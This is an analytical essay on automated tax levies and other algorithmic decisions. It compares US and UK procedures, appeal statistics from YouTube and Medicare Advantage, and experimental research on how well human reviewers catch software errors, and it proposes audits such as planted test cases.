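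Automation makes the risk of error harder to judge. Software makes fewer slips than a tired clerk, but it repeats its mistakes in every case that fits them. The Court in *Mathews* looked at how a procedure works in most cases rather than in exceptional ones, so a low average error rate could hide a fault that affects only people whose records the agency has confused with a stranger's. The value of further procedure depends on what the reviewer adds. Running the same match again adds nothing, but asking the owner whose money it is may settle the matter quickly.

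Automation also makes the government's burden look heavier. When an officer spent hours preparing a levy, a hearing added a few more. When software issues the levy for pennies, the same hearing can cost hundreds of times as much as issuing the levy, although it takes no more staff time than before. A court that compared these costs would give owners less protection the more the agency automated. Treating the savings from automation as money available for hearings would be fairer. *Mathews* leaves room for either approach, since the Court wrote that cost matters but does not settle the question alone.

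Tax debtors can rely on the test less than most people can. In *Phillips v. Commissioner* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed the government to collect tax first and hear the taxpayer afterwards, as long as a court eventually decides. The American hearing before a levy comes from a 1998 statute, which Congress could repeal.

### Seized cars and *Culley v. Marshall*

In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court considered how long an owner may have to wait. Halima Culley had lent her car to her son, and Lena Sutton had lent hers to a friend. In 2019 Alabama police stopped both drivers, found drugs and kept the cars. The state then tried to take them permanently through civil forfeiture, a court case against the property rather than its owner. The ruling would apply equally if an automated system, rather than police officers, had picked out the cars.

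Both women got their cars back as innocent owners after more than a year. They argued that the state should have given them an early hearing on whether it could keep the cars while the forfeiture cases went on. The Court held, six to three, that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on two customs cases from the 1980s instead of the *Mathews* test.

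The facts of the case favoured the majority. Alabama had filed its cases within two weeks of the seizures, both women were slow to respond, and they won once they asked the courts to recognise them as innocent owners. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent made the stronger argument about owners in general. An owner who needs a car to get to work may give up a good defence or pay to settle, and in many states the police keep some or all of the proceeds.

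An automated system would easily meet a promptness standard, because software can file every forfeiture case on time. The owner would still have to find a lawyer and answer the complaint, usually at her own expense, while going without her car.

### Two ways to take money from a debtor

In the United States, if an owner requests a hearing within the 30 days, the IRS must hold off the levy until the hearing and any Tax Court case that follows are over. The hearing officer must check that the IRS followed the law, consider alternatives such as instalment payments, and weigh the need to collect against how intrusive the levy would be. The owner can dispute the tax itself only if she had no earlier chance to do so. While she waits, interest keeps growing and the IRS's ten-year period for collecting the tax stops running.

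An owner who misses the 30-day deadline can ask for an "equivalent hearing" within a year. It covers the same matters, but the law does not stop the levy while the hearing is pending, and she cannot take the result to the Tax Court. The right to a regular hearing arises only once for each tax period. An owner who ignored the notice while she had a good job does not get a new right to a hearing if she loses the job before the levy, although she can still ask the agency to release the levy for hardship.

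The IRS can still collect in other ways while a levy is suspended. Jennifer Zuch used her hearing to argue that the IRS had credited her then husband with payments that should have reduced her own debt. During the dispute, the IRS kept her tax refunds year after year until they covered what it said she owed. In *Commissioner v. Zuch* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Tax Court could no longer decide the case, because no levy remained for it to approve or prevent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the only dissenter, objected that the ruling gives the IRS a way to avoid the Tax Court's review. Refund offsets run largely by computer, so the IRS can get around a hearing this way with little effort.

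Britain's direct recovery depends less on the debtor taking action. According to HMRC's *Issue Briefing*, every individual gets a face-to-face visit before HMRC considers taking the money. The agents confirm that they have the right person and the right debt, discuss payment and look for signs that the debtor needs help. HMRC uses the power only for debts over £1,000 and must leave at least £5,000 across the debtor's accounts.

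The American owner who owed $3,000 and had $4,000 in the bank would lose $3,000 if she did nothing. A British owner with the same figures in pounds would lose nothing through direct recovery, even if she never opened a letter, because her accounts hold less than the protected balance. Companies also get the protected balance but usually not the visit, so a bakery that trades as a limited company again has less protection than a baker who trades in her own name.

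For owners who do reply, the American hearing is better in most respects. It can consider payment plans as well as errors, and it has no test of "exceptional" hardship. A specialist court reviews the result, whereas an unsuccessful British objector has to take the case to a county court.

HMRC used direct recovery only 19 times in two years before pausing the power during the pandemic. It restarted on a small scale in September 2025 and began rolling it out more widely in April 2026. HMRC can afford to visit every debtor at that volume, but not the 4.8 million people and companies it estimates have small tax debts. It therefore proposed a second, largely automated power to take monthly instalments in its June consultation.

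| | US hearing before a levy | UK direct recovery | UK instalment proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contact without a request | None for a fully automated levy | A visit to individuals, but not usually to companies | A manual review if HMRC finds signs that the debtor needs extra support |
| Time to object before money leaves | 30 days | 30 days | 14 days, and then at any time until the last deduction |
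| Sum left in the bank | No fixed sum in an ordinary account | At least £5,000 across all accounts | No fixed sum, but HMRC estimates what the debtor can afford |
| Effect of a timely objection | The levy waits | The bank keeps holding the money but does not transfer it | Deductions pause, and stay paused during an appeal |

One improvement on direct recovery is that a debtor who falls ill in the sixth month could object at that point. An officer who took no part in the original decision would review each objection, and HMRC would refund wrongful deductions and any bank charges they caused. But a complaint about how HMRC handled the case would not stop the deductions, so an owner who filed a complaint instead of an objection would keep paying until someone noticed the mistake.

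The affordability estimate is the weakest part. HMRC normally asks debtors about their income and spending, but this power is for people who have not replied, so HMRC would use its own tax records and possibly data from credit reference agencies. It would generally aim to take no more than half of someone's disposable income. In HMRC's example, a sole trader whose last known profit was £30,000 might pay £250 a month. But a trader may have stopped answering letters because the business failed after that last return. HMRC is likely to have older information about debtors who have been in touch less. It accepts that an automated system could not assess affordability perfectly in every case, and relies on debtors to object if the estimate is wrong.

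*ICAEW calls for safeguards on proposed tax debt recoveries* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the accountants' institute ICAEW asked for strong protections if the plan went ahead. *HMRC bank account raid powers spark concern over burden of proof* (Harris-Davison and Grice, 2026) described worries about how HMRC calculates the debts. That concern has a basis in tax law, which lets HMRC estimate the bill of someone who files no return and enforce the estimate unless they file in time to replace it. The people least likely to reply may therefore also have the debts that are least reliably calculated.

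The government has decided to proceed with bank deductions for tax debts of up to £5,000, with draft legislation due in summer 2027, according to Financial News' *Government presses on with HMRC bank deductions for tax debts* (2026). Deductions would start in July 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *HMRC Can Already Take Money From Bank Accounts Over Unpaid Tax* (2026). Parliament still has time to add a protected balance. The 2025 Act on benefit debts comes close to this by requiring officials to leave debtors enough for essential living expenses.

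### How few people object

YouTube's Content ID has automatically enforced property rights in more cases than any tax office. It compares uploaded videos with files that copyright holders supply. The copyright holder can block a matching video or take its advertising income, and usually takes the income. Both sides have something to lose, since the claimant may own the music and the uploader made the video.

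Content ID handled 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes. Of those who lost and appealed within YouTube's process, 75% won. 10,698 claims reached the stage where the copyright holder must sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

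The copyright holder, not YouTube, considers an uploader's dispute first. In the first half of 2021, the period that YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* covers, a claim expired if its owner did not respond within 30 days. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, on the second half of 2023, counts expired claims as wins for uploaders, so a win may mean only that the copyright holder did not respond in time.

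Uploaders also have reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. Many videos earn too little to justify the effort. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* warns that disputing without a valid reason can lead the copyright owner to request removal, which puts a strike on the uploader's account if the request is valid. An uploader who is unsure of the law may prefer to give up the advertising money. YouTube makes the wait easier by generally setting aside a video's income during a dispute and paying it to whoever wins.

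The pattern is similar in Medicare Advantage, though it concerns health care rather than property. Private insurers in this scheme cover Americans entitled to Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people, and must approve some treatments in advance. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. Insurers use both staff and software to decide, and these figures do not separate the two.

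KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a newer reversal rate of 67%, for 2025. This figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the drop does not show that insurers became stricter. Insurers do not have to include the number of appeals in these new public reports, although Medicare Advantage insurers have had to report it to the government for several years.

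### Why a high success rate does not give the error rate

If a tax office levies 1,000 bank accounts, ten owners object and eight of them win, the success rate of objections is 80%, but that rate doesn't show how many levies were wrong. Those eight may have been the only mistakes, and their owners may have objected because they had receipts. There could also have been 800 wrong levies, with objections from only the ten owners who opened the letter.

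The published figures also don't show how often undisputed decisions are wrong. If every successful Content ID dispute exposed a wrong claim and every undisputed claim was right, about 0.35% of claims were wrong in 2025. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, 67% were wrong, or well over a billion claims. Neither assumption is plausible. For Medicare Advantage, the same two calculations put the share of refusals that were wrong at about 9% and 81%.

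The Supreme Court ran into this problem in *Mathews*. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that more than half of the people who took their appeals far enough had won. The Court answered that the error rate among all decisions also matters. That was right, but dividing reversals by all decisions assumes that the decision was correct for everyone who gave up.

Even among people who appeal, reversals are an imperfect count of errors. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that an insurer may also reverse to avoid the next stage, where an independent body hears the case and a loss can lower the plan's public quality rating. Some people also lose an appeal although they were right.

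That analysis also shows that success varies widely with the kind of care, using reports from the US health department's inspector general. Patients appealed 18% of refusals of nursing facility care and won 95% of those appeals. They appealed 31% of refusals of inpatient rehabilitation and won 43%, and appealed 36% of refusals of long-term hospital care and won 36%. Success fell as the appeal rate rose, as one would expect if patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal. If so, the refusals that nobody appealed would be wrong less often than the appealed ones. But this pattern rests on only three kinds of care, and insurers refused them at very different rates, from 12% for nursing facilities to 65% for long-term hospitals. The sickest patients, who may have the best cases, may also be the least able to appeal.

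A better way to measure errors is to check cases that nobody disputed. Germany's tax offices do this when they select returns at random for a full examination. To test Content ID without relying on complaints, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert privately uploaded several thousand videos for *Out of Tune?*. They found an over-enforcement rate of 45% (videos wrongly flagged) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (videos wrongly missed). They attributed the wrongful flags largely to "copyright trolls", who claim rights they do not have, rather than to the matching technology.

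The 45% is strong evidence that the 0.35% is much too low, but it is not the share of YouTube's real claims that are wrong, because that depends on what people actually upload. A tax office could run a more direct test by having someone examine a few hundred undisputed levies a month.

Review can also continue without a new request. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to the independent body. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and the federal marketplace have no such step. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% for Medicaid insurers and 43% for marketplace insurers. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. The schemes differ in other ways, so the figures don't prove this, but the same rule would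 cost little to add to objections against a levy.

### When software writes the appeal

The effort of writing a formal letter has kept the number of appeals down, and AI has removed most of that effort. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints about banks and lenders to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Shin, Kim and Shin, in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, studied more than a million such complaints and found that people who used these tools were more likely to get relief from the company. Those people may have differed in other ways, but the researchers' experiments also suggested that the clearer writing helped.

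Counterforce Health, an American start-up, offers patients free software that drafts an appeal against a health insurer's refusal, using the refusal letter and the policy. Nearly nine in ten refusals in Medicare Advantage go unchallenged, so even a modest increase in appeals would reverse many of them. An owner facing a levy could similarly use a general-purpose model to explain the notice, find the deadline and work out which of HMRC's five grounds fits her facts, but not if the notice went to an old address.

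Making appeals easier to draft also produces bad ones. In 2023 Felicity Harber appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty of about £3,265 for failing to notify HMRC of tax due on the sale of a property. She cited nine earlier cases that an AI system had invented. The tribunal had to establish that the cases did not exist. It accepted that she had not known this and dismissed her appeal.

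The volume of submissions is the larger problem. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair dismissal claims, has attributed part of a steep rise in its caseload to AI tools. In Britain, The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a software service that drafts objections to planning applications for £45. Neighbours' objections drafted this way work against an owner, who has to wait for permission to build while officials read them.

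The effect of a longer queue depends on whether enforcement waits for review. If it does, debtors with no case gain more time and so have more reason to appeal. If it does not, owners with good cases bear the delay, because the authority already has their money. Authorities that receive thousands of machine-written objections will be tempted to stop pausing enforcement, narrow the grounds for review or require objections to be sent by signed-for post. Charging interest on the debt throughout the wait, as the IRS does, deters empty appeals and burdens people with good cases less than those measures do, provided that those who win do not have to pay it. A protected balance also helps during a long queue, because the owner can still buy food while she waits.

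## What a human reviewer notices and misses

When an owner objects in time, an official opens her file, but she keeps her money only if the official notices what is wrong. "A human checked it" sounds like a statement about procedure, but owners reasonably take it to mean that the reviewer would probably have caught a mistake. That may be true in some offices and not others, and nobody can tell without measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes.

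### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists documented automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over contrary evidence, in aviation and other fields long before the current generation of AI. An official with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation, such as approving a levy even though the file contains proof of payment. She may also miss something because the software did not flag it, such as a protest letter.

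*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists suspected causes of automation bias, including tiredness, heavy workloads, complicated tasks, lack of training and how a screen presents information. Reviewers also seem to take more care when they have to answer for the result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on child welfare staff in the United States, cites research in which accountability reduced the bias and other research suggesting that time pressure may increase it.

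People can also trust a program too little. People with algorithm aversion reject a program's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, often because they have seen it make a mistake. An official who has seen the software confuse two taxpayers might ignore its correct warning that a debtor is bankrupt, so aversion can also cost owners money.

The AI Act requires that reviewers be kept aware of automation bias, but not of other biases. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that developers may treat this as a duty to print a notice, and that stronger measures could make reviewers so suspicious that they reject good outputs. The law may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error as long as machines do not gain the power to decide. That choice suits levies fairly well, because wrongly refusing a levy usually just delays a payment, while wrongly approving one may leave a family without money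 for rent.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose software proposes 1,000 levies, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong levies and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Her hit rate, the share of wrong levies she rejects, is 80%. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct levies she rejects, is 10%. She approves 865 levies, and only 10 of those are wrong, so her review cuts the share of wrong levies from 5% to about 1.2%.

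Suppose a colleague rejects 100 of the same 1,000 levies at random. On average he will reject 5 wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so his hit rate and false alarm rate are both 10%. His file would show 100 rejections, but 45 of the 900 levies he approves would be wrong, which is still 5%, as if nobody had reviewed them. A review makes the remaining decisions more accurate only if the hit rate is higher than the false alarm rate.

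The careful reviewer might still look bad to her manager. Of her 135 rejections, 95 were mistakes, because correct levies are much more common than wrong ones. A manager who checked only her rejections would probably tell her to reject fewer levies, and she would then miss more wrong ones.

### Teachers who checked a wrong mark

The most informative tests of what reviewers notice were done in schools, offices and online panels, not tax offices, so they give only indirect evidence of what might happen with levies.

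In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the right mark by counting. In one version, four answers were correct and the student deserved 8. In the other, one was correct and the student deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher a version and, also at random, told them that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

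When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the correct one under the colleague's label and 1.59 points under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. When the mark was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points under the colleague's label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

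An extra 0.30 points on a ten-point scale is a modest effect. The error that remained under both labels is more worrying. The original mark was three points off, and the teachers, who had the answer key, corrected on average only about a third to just over half of that. Some may have seen the error and chosen to be kind, since several commented that they take a pupil's circumstances into account, but kindness can't explain why so many left a good student with too low a mark.

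The teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," said Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings are weak evidence about what caused the deference. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. An agency that picked its most technically confident staff to supervise its software might therefore get the people most likely to defer to it.

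A levy is like a harsh mark, and releasing a levy is like a lenient one. If officials behaved like these teachers, labeling the recommendation as AI would make them more likely to let a wrong levy stand, but not a wrong release.

### Errors that only someone who knows the rules can see

Reviewers may catch nearly all mistakes of one kind and miss most mistakes of another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, which participants had to accept or mark as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had errors.

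Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those in which the figure appeared in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught just 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the definitions in the instructions. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can count the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and 79% of participants wrongly flagged it as an error.

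By analogy, an official would probably notice that a levy was for $30,000 when the debt was $3,000. She is less likely to notice that the pension payment behind the debt was exempt from tax. Tax officials know their rules better than people recruited online know emissions accounting, so they should do better than 31%, but the experiment does not show how much better. An owner whose case depends on an obscure rule would do well to cite it in her objection.

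The participants' attitudes mattered more than their age, sex or ethnicity. Those who had said they were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

People can be worse at correcting large errors than small ones. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. They were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was slightly off, and when they did adjust it, they changed it by less. This is understandable, because the short profiles gave them little to help them recognise a bad estimate. A tax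 official who sees only the name, the debt and the software's recommendation is in the same position.

### Biased advice

Reviewers are also supposed to stop software from discriminating. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias when they chose without advice, but they followed a simulated AI's severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

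Professionals were less obedient in a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well their choices performed.

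One group of professionals decided without a model's recommendations. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. On their own, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The AI Act relies on awareness to protect people against automation bias, but these professionals knew about the risk and still let the model influence them.

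Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Both findings can be true. A person may reject nearly half of a model's recommendations and still be swayed often enough to change who gets the loans, so a high override rate does not guarantee independent judgement.

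Earlier Dutch research by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that other evidence contradicted. In experiments with 605 and 904 people, they gave no more weight to the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whatever the source. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor the ethnic pattern. It ran soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert.

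The scandal may also explain part of the contrast with the Greek teachers. Another possible reason is that deference depends on whether the machine is too harsh or too lenient, which earlier experiments on trust in algorithms had not varied at random. Even if the Dutch result held everywhere, owners could not rely on it, because it compares trust in a machine with trust in a human adviser, and an official who defers too much to both will still approve a wrong levy.

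### Clerks, caseworkers and call screeners

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. It placed 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. People in the third profile were shut out of most job programmes because the system classed them as lacking "employment potential", and they had no right of appeal, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains.

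Clerks at Polish job centres could change the profile the program assigned, which made them the main safeguard. The digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the program was objective may all have contributed. The low rate suggests rubber-stamping, but nobody appears to have measured how many profiles were wrong, so we can't tell whether the clerks were careless. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that ministerial rules, rather than a statute, governed the use of people's data.

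In Britain, the Home Office uses a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should pursue. The Guardian reported in November 2024, from documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. The Home Office replied that an official considers every recommendation individually. That may be so, but rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting one, which took a single click. The Guardian did not report how often officials disagreed with the tool or how often it was wrong.

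*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* contains the most encouraging field evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

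The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence. The Polish clerks also interviewed people, but they had to fit each answer into preset options, such as the 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk could still have changed the profile if an answer fitted none of the options, but little on the form would have helped her justify the change. An official reviewing a levy would be more like the hotline staff if she had the owner's letter and recent bank statements, and more like the clerks if she had only the agency's data.

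### Ben Green's critique

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore make governments' use of flawed software look legitimate without making it safe. They also shift blame for errors, such as a wrongful levy, from the agency that bought the system and the company that built it to the official who approved the output.

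Sele and Chugunova's experiment somewhat supports the point about legitimacy. When students had to accept an estimate as it stood, they preferred the model to an equally accurate human source 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that preference by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Lawmakers may react similarly to a bill that promises a human reviewer.

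The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) shares part of Green's concern. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that adding a person should not be a way to deflect accountability, and that reviewers often lack real authority to overrule a system. Some avoid overruling it because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. One of its examples is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it.

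The main reply to Green is that reviewers fail because organisations design their jobs badly, and that better design can help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions for effective oversight that other researchers had proposed. The reviewer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. A levy officer with full authority and a well-designed screen would still fail the last condition if her bosses praised her only for speed.

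Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and focus on borderline cases. They also wanted to know exactly what their role was and to discuss cases with other reviewers. These are sensible ideas for a levy office, but the researchers did not measure whether they help people catch more errors, and twelve participants would have been too few to tell.

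Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers fail because of human limits or because of their working conditions. The Greek teachers support Green, since they were experts with a simple checklist and still left much of the error in place. But they were marking an imaginary student's work in exchange for a 50-cent donation to charity, so they may not have been very motivated. The hotline staff, who had real cases and independent information, support the view that working conditions matter more.

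Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public or its representatives would then review that justification. Green does not propose removing people, and advocates of better design have no good reason to object, because an agency that had improved its reviewers' work could meet the requirement by publishing their hit rate. An agency that had never measured the hit rate would have to do so before relying on reviewers for protection.

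### Remedies

The simplest way to stop software from influencing a reviewer is to hide its output until she has recorded her own view. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, using 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

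The reviewer has to commit herself on the particular case, not just in general terms. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, every professional stated general preferences before seeing any applicants, and the generic model still swayed them. Similarly, an official who has said she takes hardship seriously can be persuaded to discount it in a particular case. The health project screeners discussed earlier also followed AI advice on subjective questions more often when it came with written reasons.

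Judging a case before seeing the software's recommendation takes officials more time, so an agency could do this for only a random tenth of cases. Comparing those cases with the rest would also show how much the recommendation influences reviewers. If officials disagreed with the software in 8% of cases when they judged first but overruled it in only 1% when they saw its recommendation first, they would have to explain the difference. They might be deferring to the software, or they might have changed their minds because its output included facts they had missed.

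**Equal effort for yes and no.** Beck and colleagues tested an arrangement much like the one reported at the Home Office. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The extra work therefore pushed people towards approval. For levies, that would be harmful, because a missed error harms the owner more than a false alarm harms the agency.

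Also requiring an explanation for every approval would remove the imbalance, but officials who write the same sentence fifty times a day soon start pasting it in. A better form would ask for a fact that the reviewer can get only by reading the file, such as the date of the debtor's last payment or the balance left for living expenses. The agency could then check a sample of the answers against the files.

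The evidence that reviewers do better with more time is mixed. Among Beck and colleagues' participants, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers controlled for other differences, people who spent longer caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also raised more false alarms. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may just have been more conscientious. Some offices allow only seconds per case, which is surely too little, but extra minutes help only if the reviewer has something to look up or someone to call.

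Offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth had no meaningful effect either. The sum was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so a stronger incentive might work better.

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping cases it knows to be wrong into their queue and counting how many they reject. It should also plant correct cases, to measure how often reviewers reject those by mistake. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. A levy office would need to use fictional debtors or reliably withdraw the planted cases before a letter reached a real person.

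Planting errors in an experiment also makes them more common, and people are better at finding things they see often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Beck and colleagues' participants faced errors in four of the seven scored tables. Officials who see one wrong levy in fifty will probably be less vigilant, so laboratory hit rates may overstate the share of errors they catch.

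The test can mislead if the planted errors are too easy. If Beck and colleagues had planted only swapped digits, they would have reported a hit rate of 82% for people who caught just 31% of the errors that required the rules to spot. In software security, one AI (the checker) often reviews code written by another (the builder). To detect this problem there, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means that the checker tends to miss the errors the builder makes.

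Suppose 5% of proposed levies are wrong and reviewers miss 20% of planted errors. If the reviewers' failures were independent of the software's, about 1% of all proposals would be wrong and still pass review (5% × 20%). But if reviewers miss 60% of the software's own errors, 3% would pass, and Ghanem's ratio would be 3. This could easily happen, because a case where two debtors share a name and a birthday is hard for both the software and the reviewer. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the software's decision before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which is another reason for reviewers to judge the case first.

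Planted errors also give reviewers prompt feedback, which they otherwise rarely get. An official who learns within a day that she missed a planted error can still remember why she approved the decision. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

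### What an override rate can prove

Agencies often know their override rate, since the system records what staff reject. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the override rate is e × h + (1 − e) × f. For the careful reviewer described earlier, it is 5% × 80% + 95% × 10%, or 13.5%. Many other combinations of e, h and f give the same total, so an agency cannot tell from the override rate alone how well anybody is reviewing.

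The same is true of a very low override rate. Suppose officials in each of three tax offices review 10,000 proposed levies and reject 50, a rate of 0.5%.

| Office | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | Hit rate | Wrong levies that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 0 | 10% | 450 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 50 |

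Offices A, B and C all have low override rates, but their reviews differ in quality. Office A has excellent reviewers and good software. Reviewers in office B object only to real errors, but they miss nine in ten of them. Reviewers in office C have been blocking valid levies. A newspaper that looked only at the override rate would accuse all three offices of rubber-stamping, and a minister could defend all three by saying that the software rarely needs correcting.

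To tell the offices apart, someone has to measure the software's error rate without relying on the reviewers. Even a rough figure helps, because reviewers cannot have caught more errors than the number of times they objected. If one in ten Polish profiles was wrong, clerks who changed fewer than one in a hundred corrected less than a tenth of the errors, whereas they could have corrected them all if only one in 200 was wrong.

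An agency can use a modest audit to estimate what share of wrong levies its officials catch. Suppose the officials reject 50 of 10,000 proposed levies, and a second look shows that 40 of those rejections were right. The agency then picks 400 of the 9,950 approved levies at random, has someone investigate each from scratch, and finds 16 wrong, or 4%. That implies the officials approved about 400 wrong levies and caught only 40 of roughly 440, or 9%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%, but even 16% would be too low to justify telling owners that a human had checked. If the investigators work while the bank is still holding the money, as American banks must for 21 days, the agency can also release the wrong levies it finds.

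The investigators must not see the software's recommendation or the first official's decision, or they may repeat the same mistake. They also need evidence from outside the agency's files, because the files would seem to confirm a mistake like the one about the stranger's pension.

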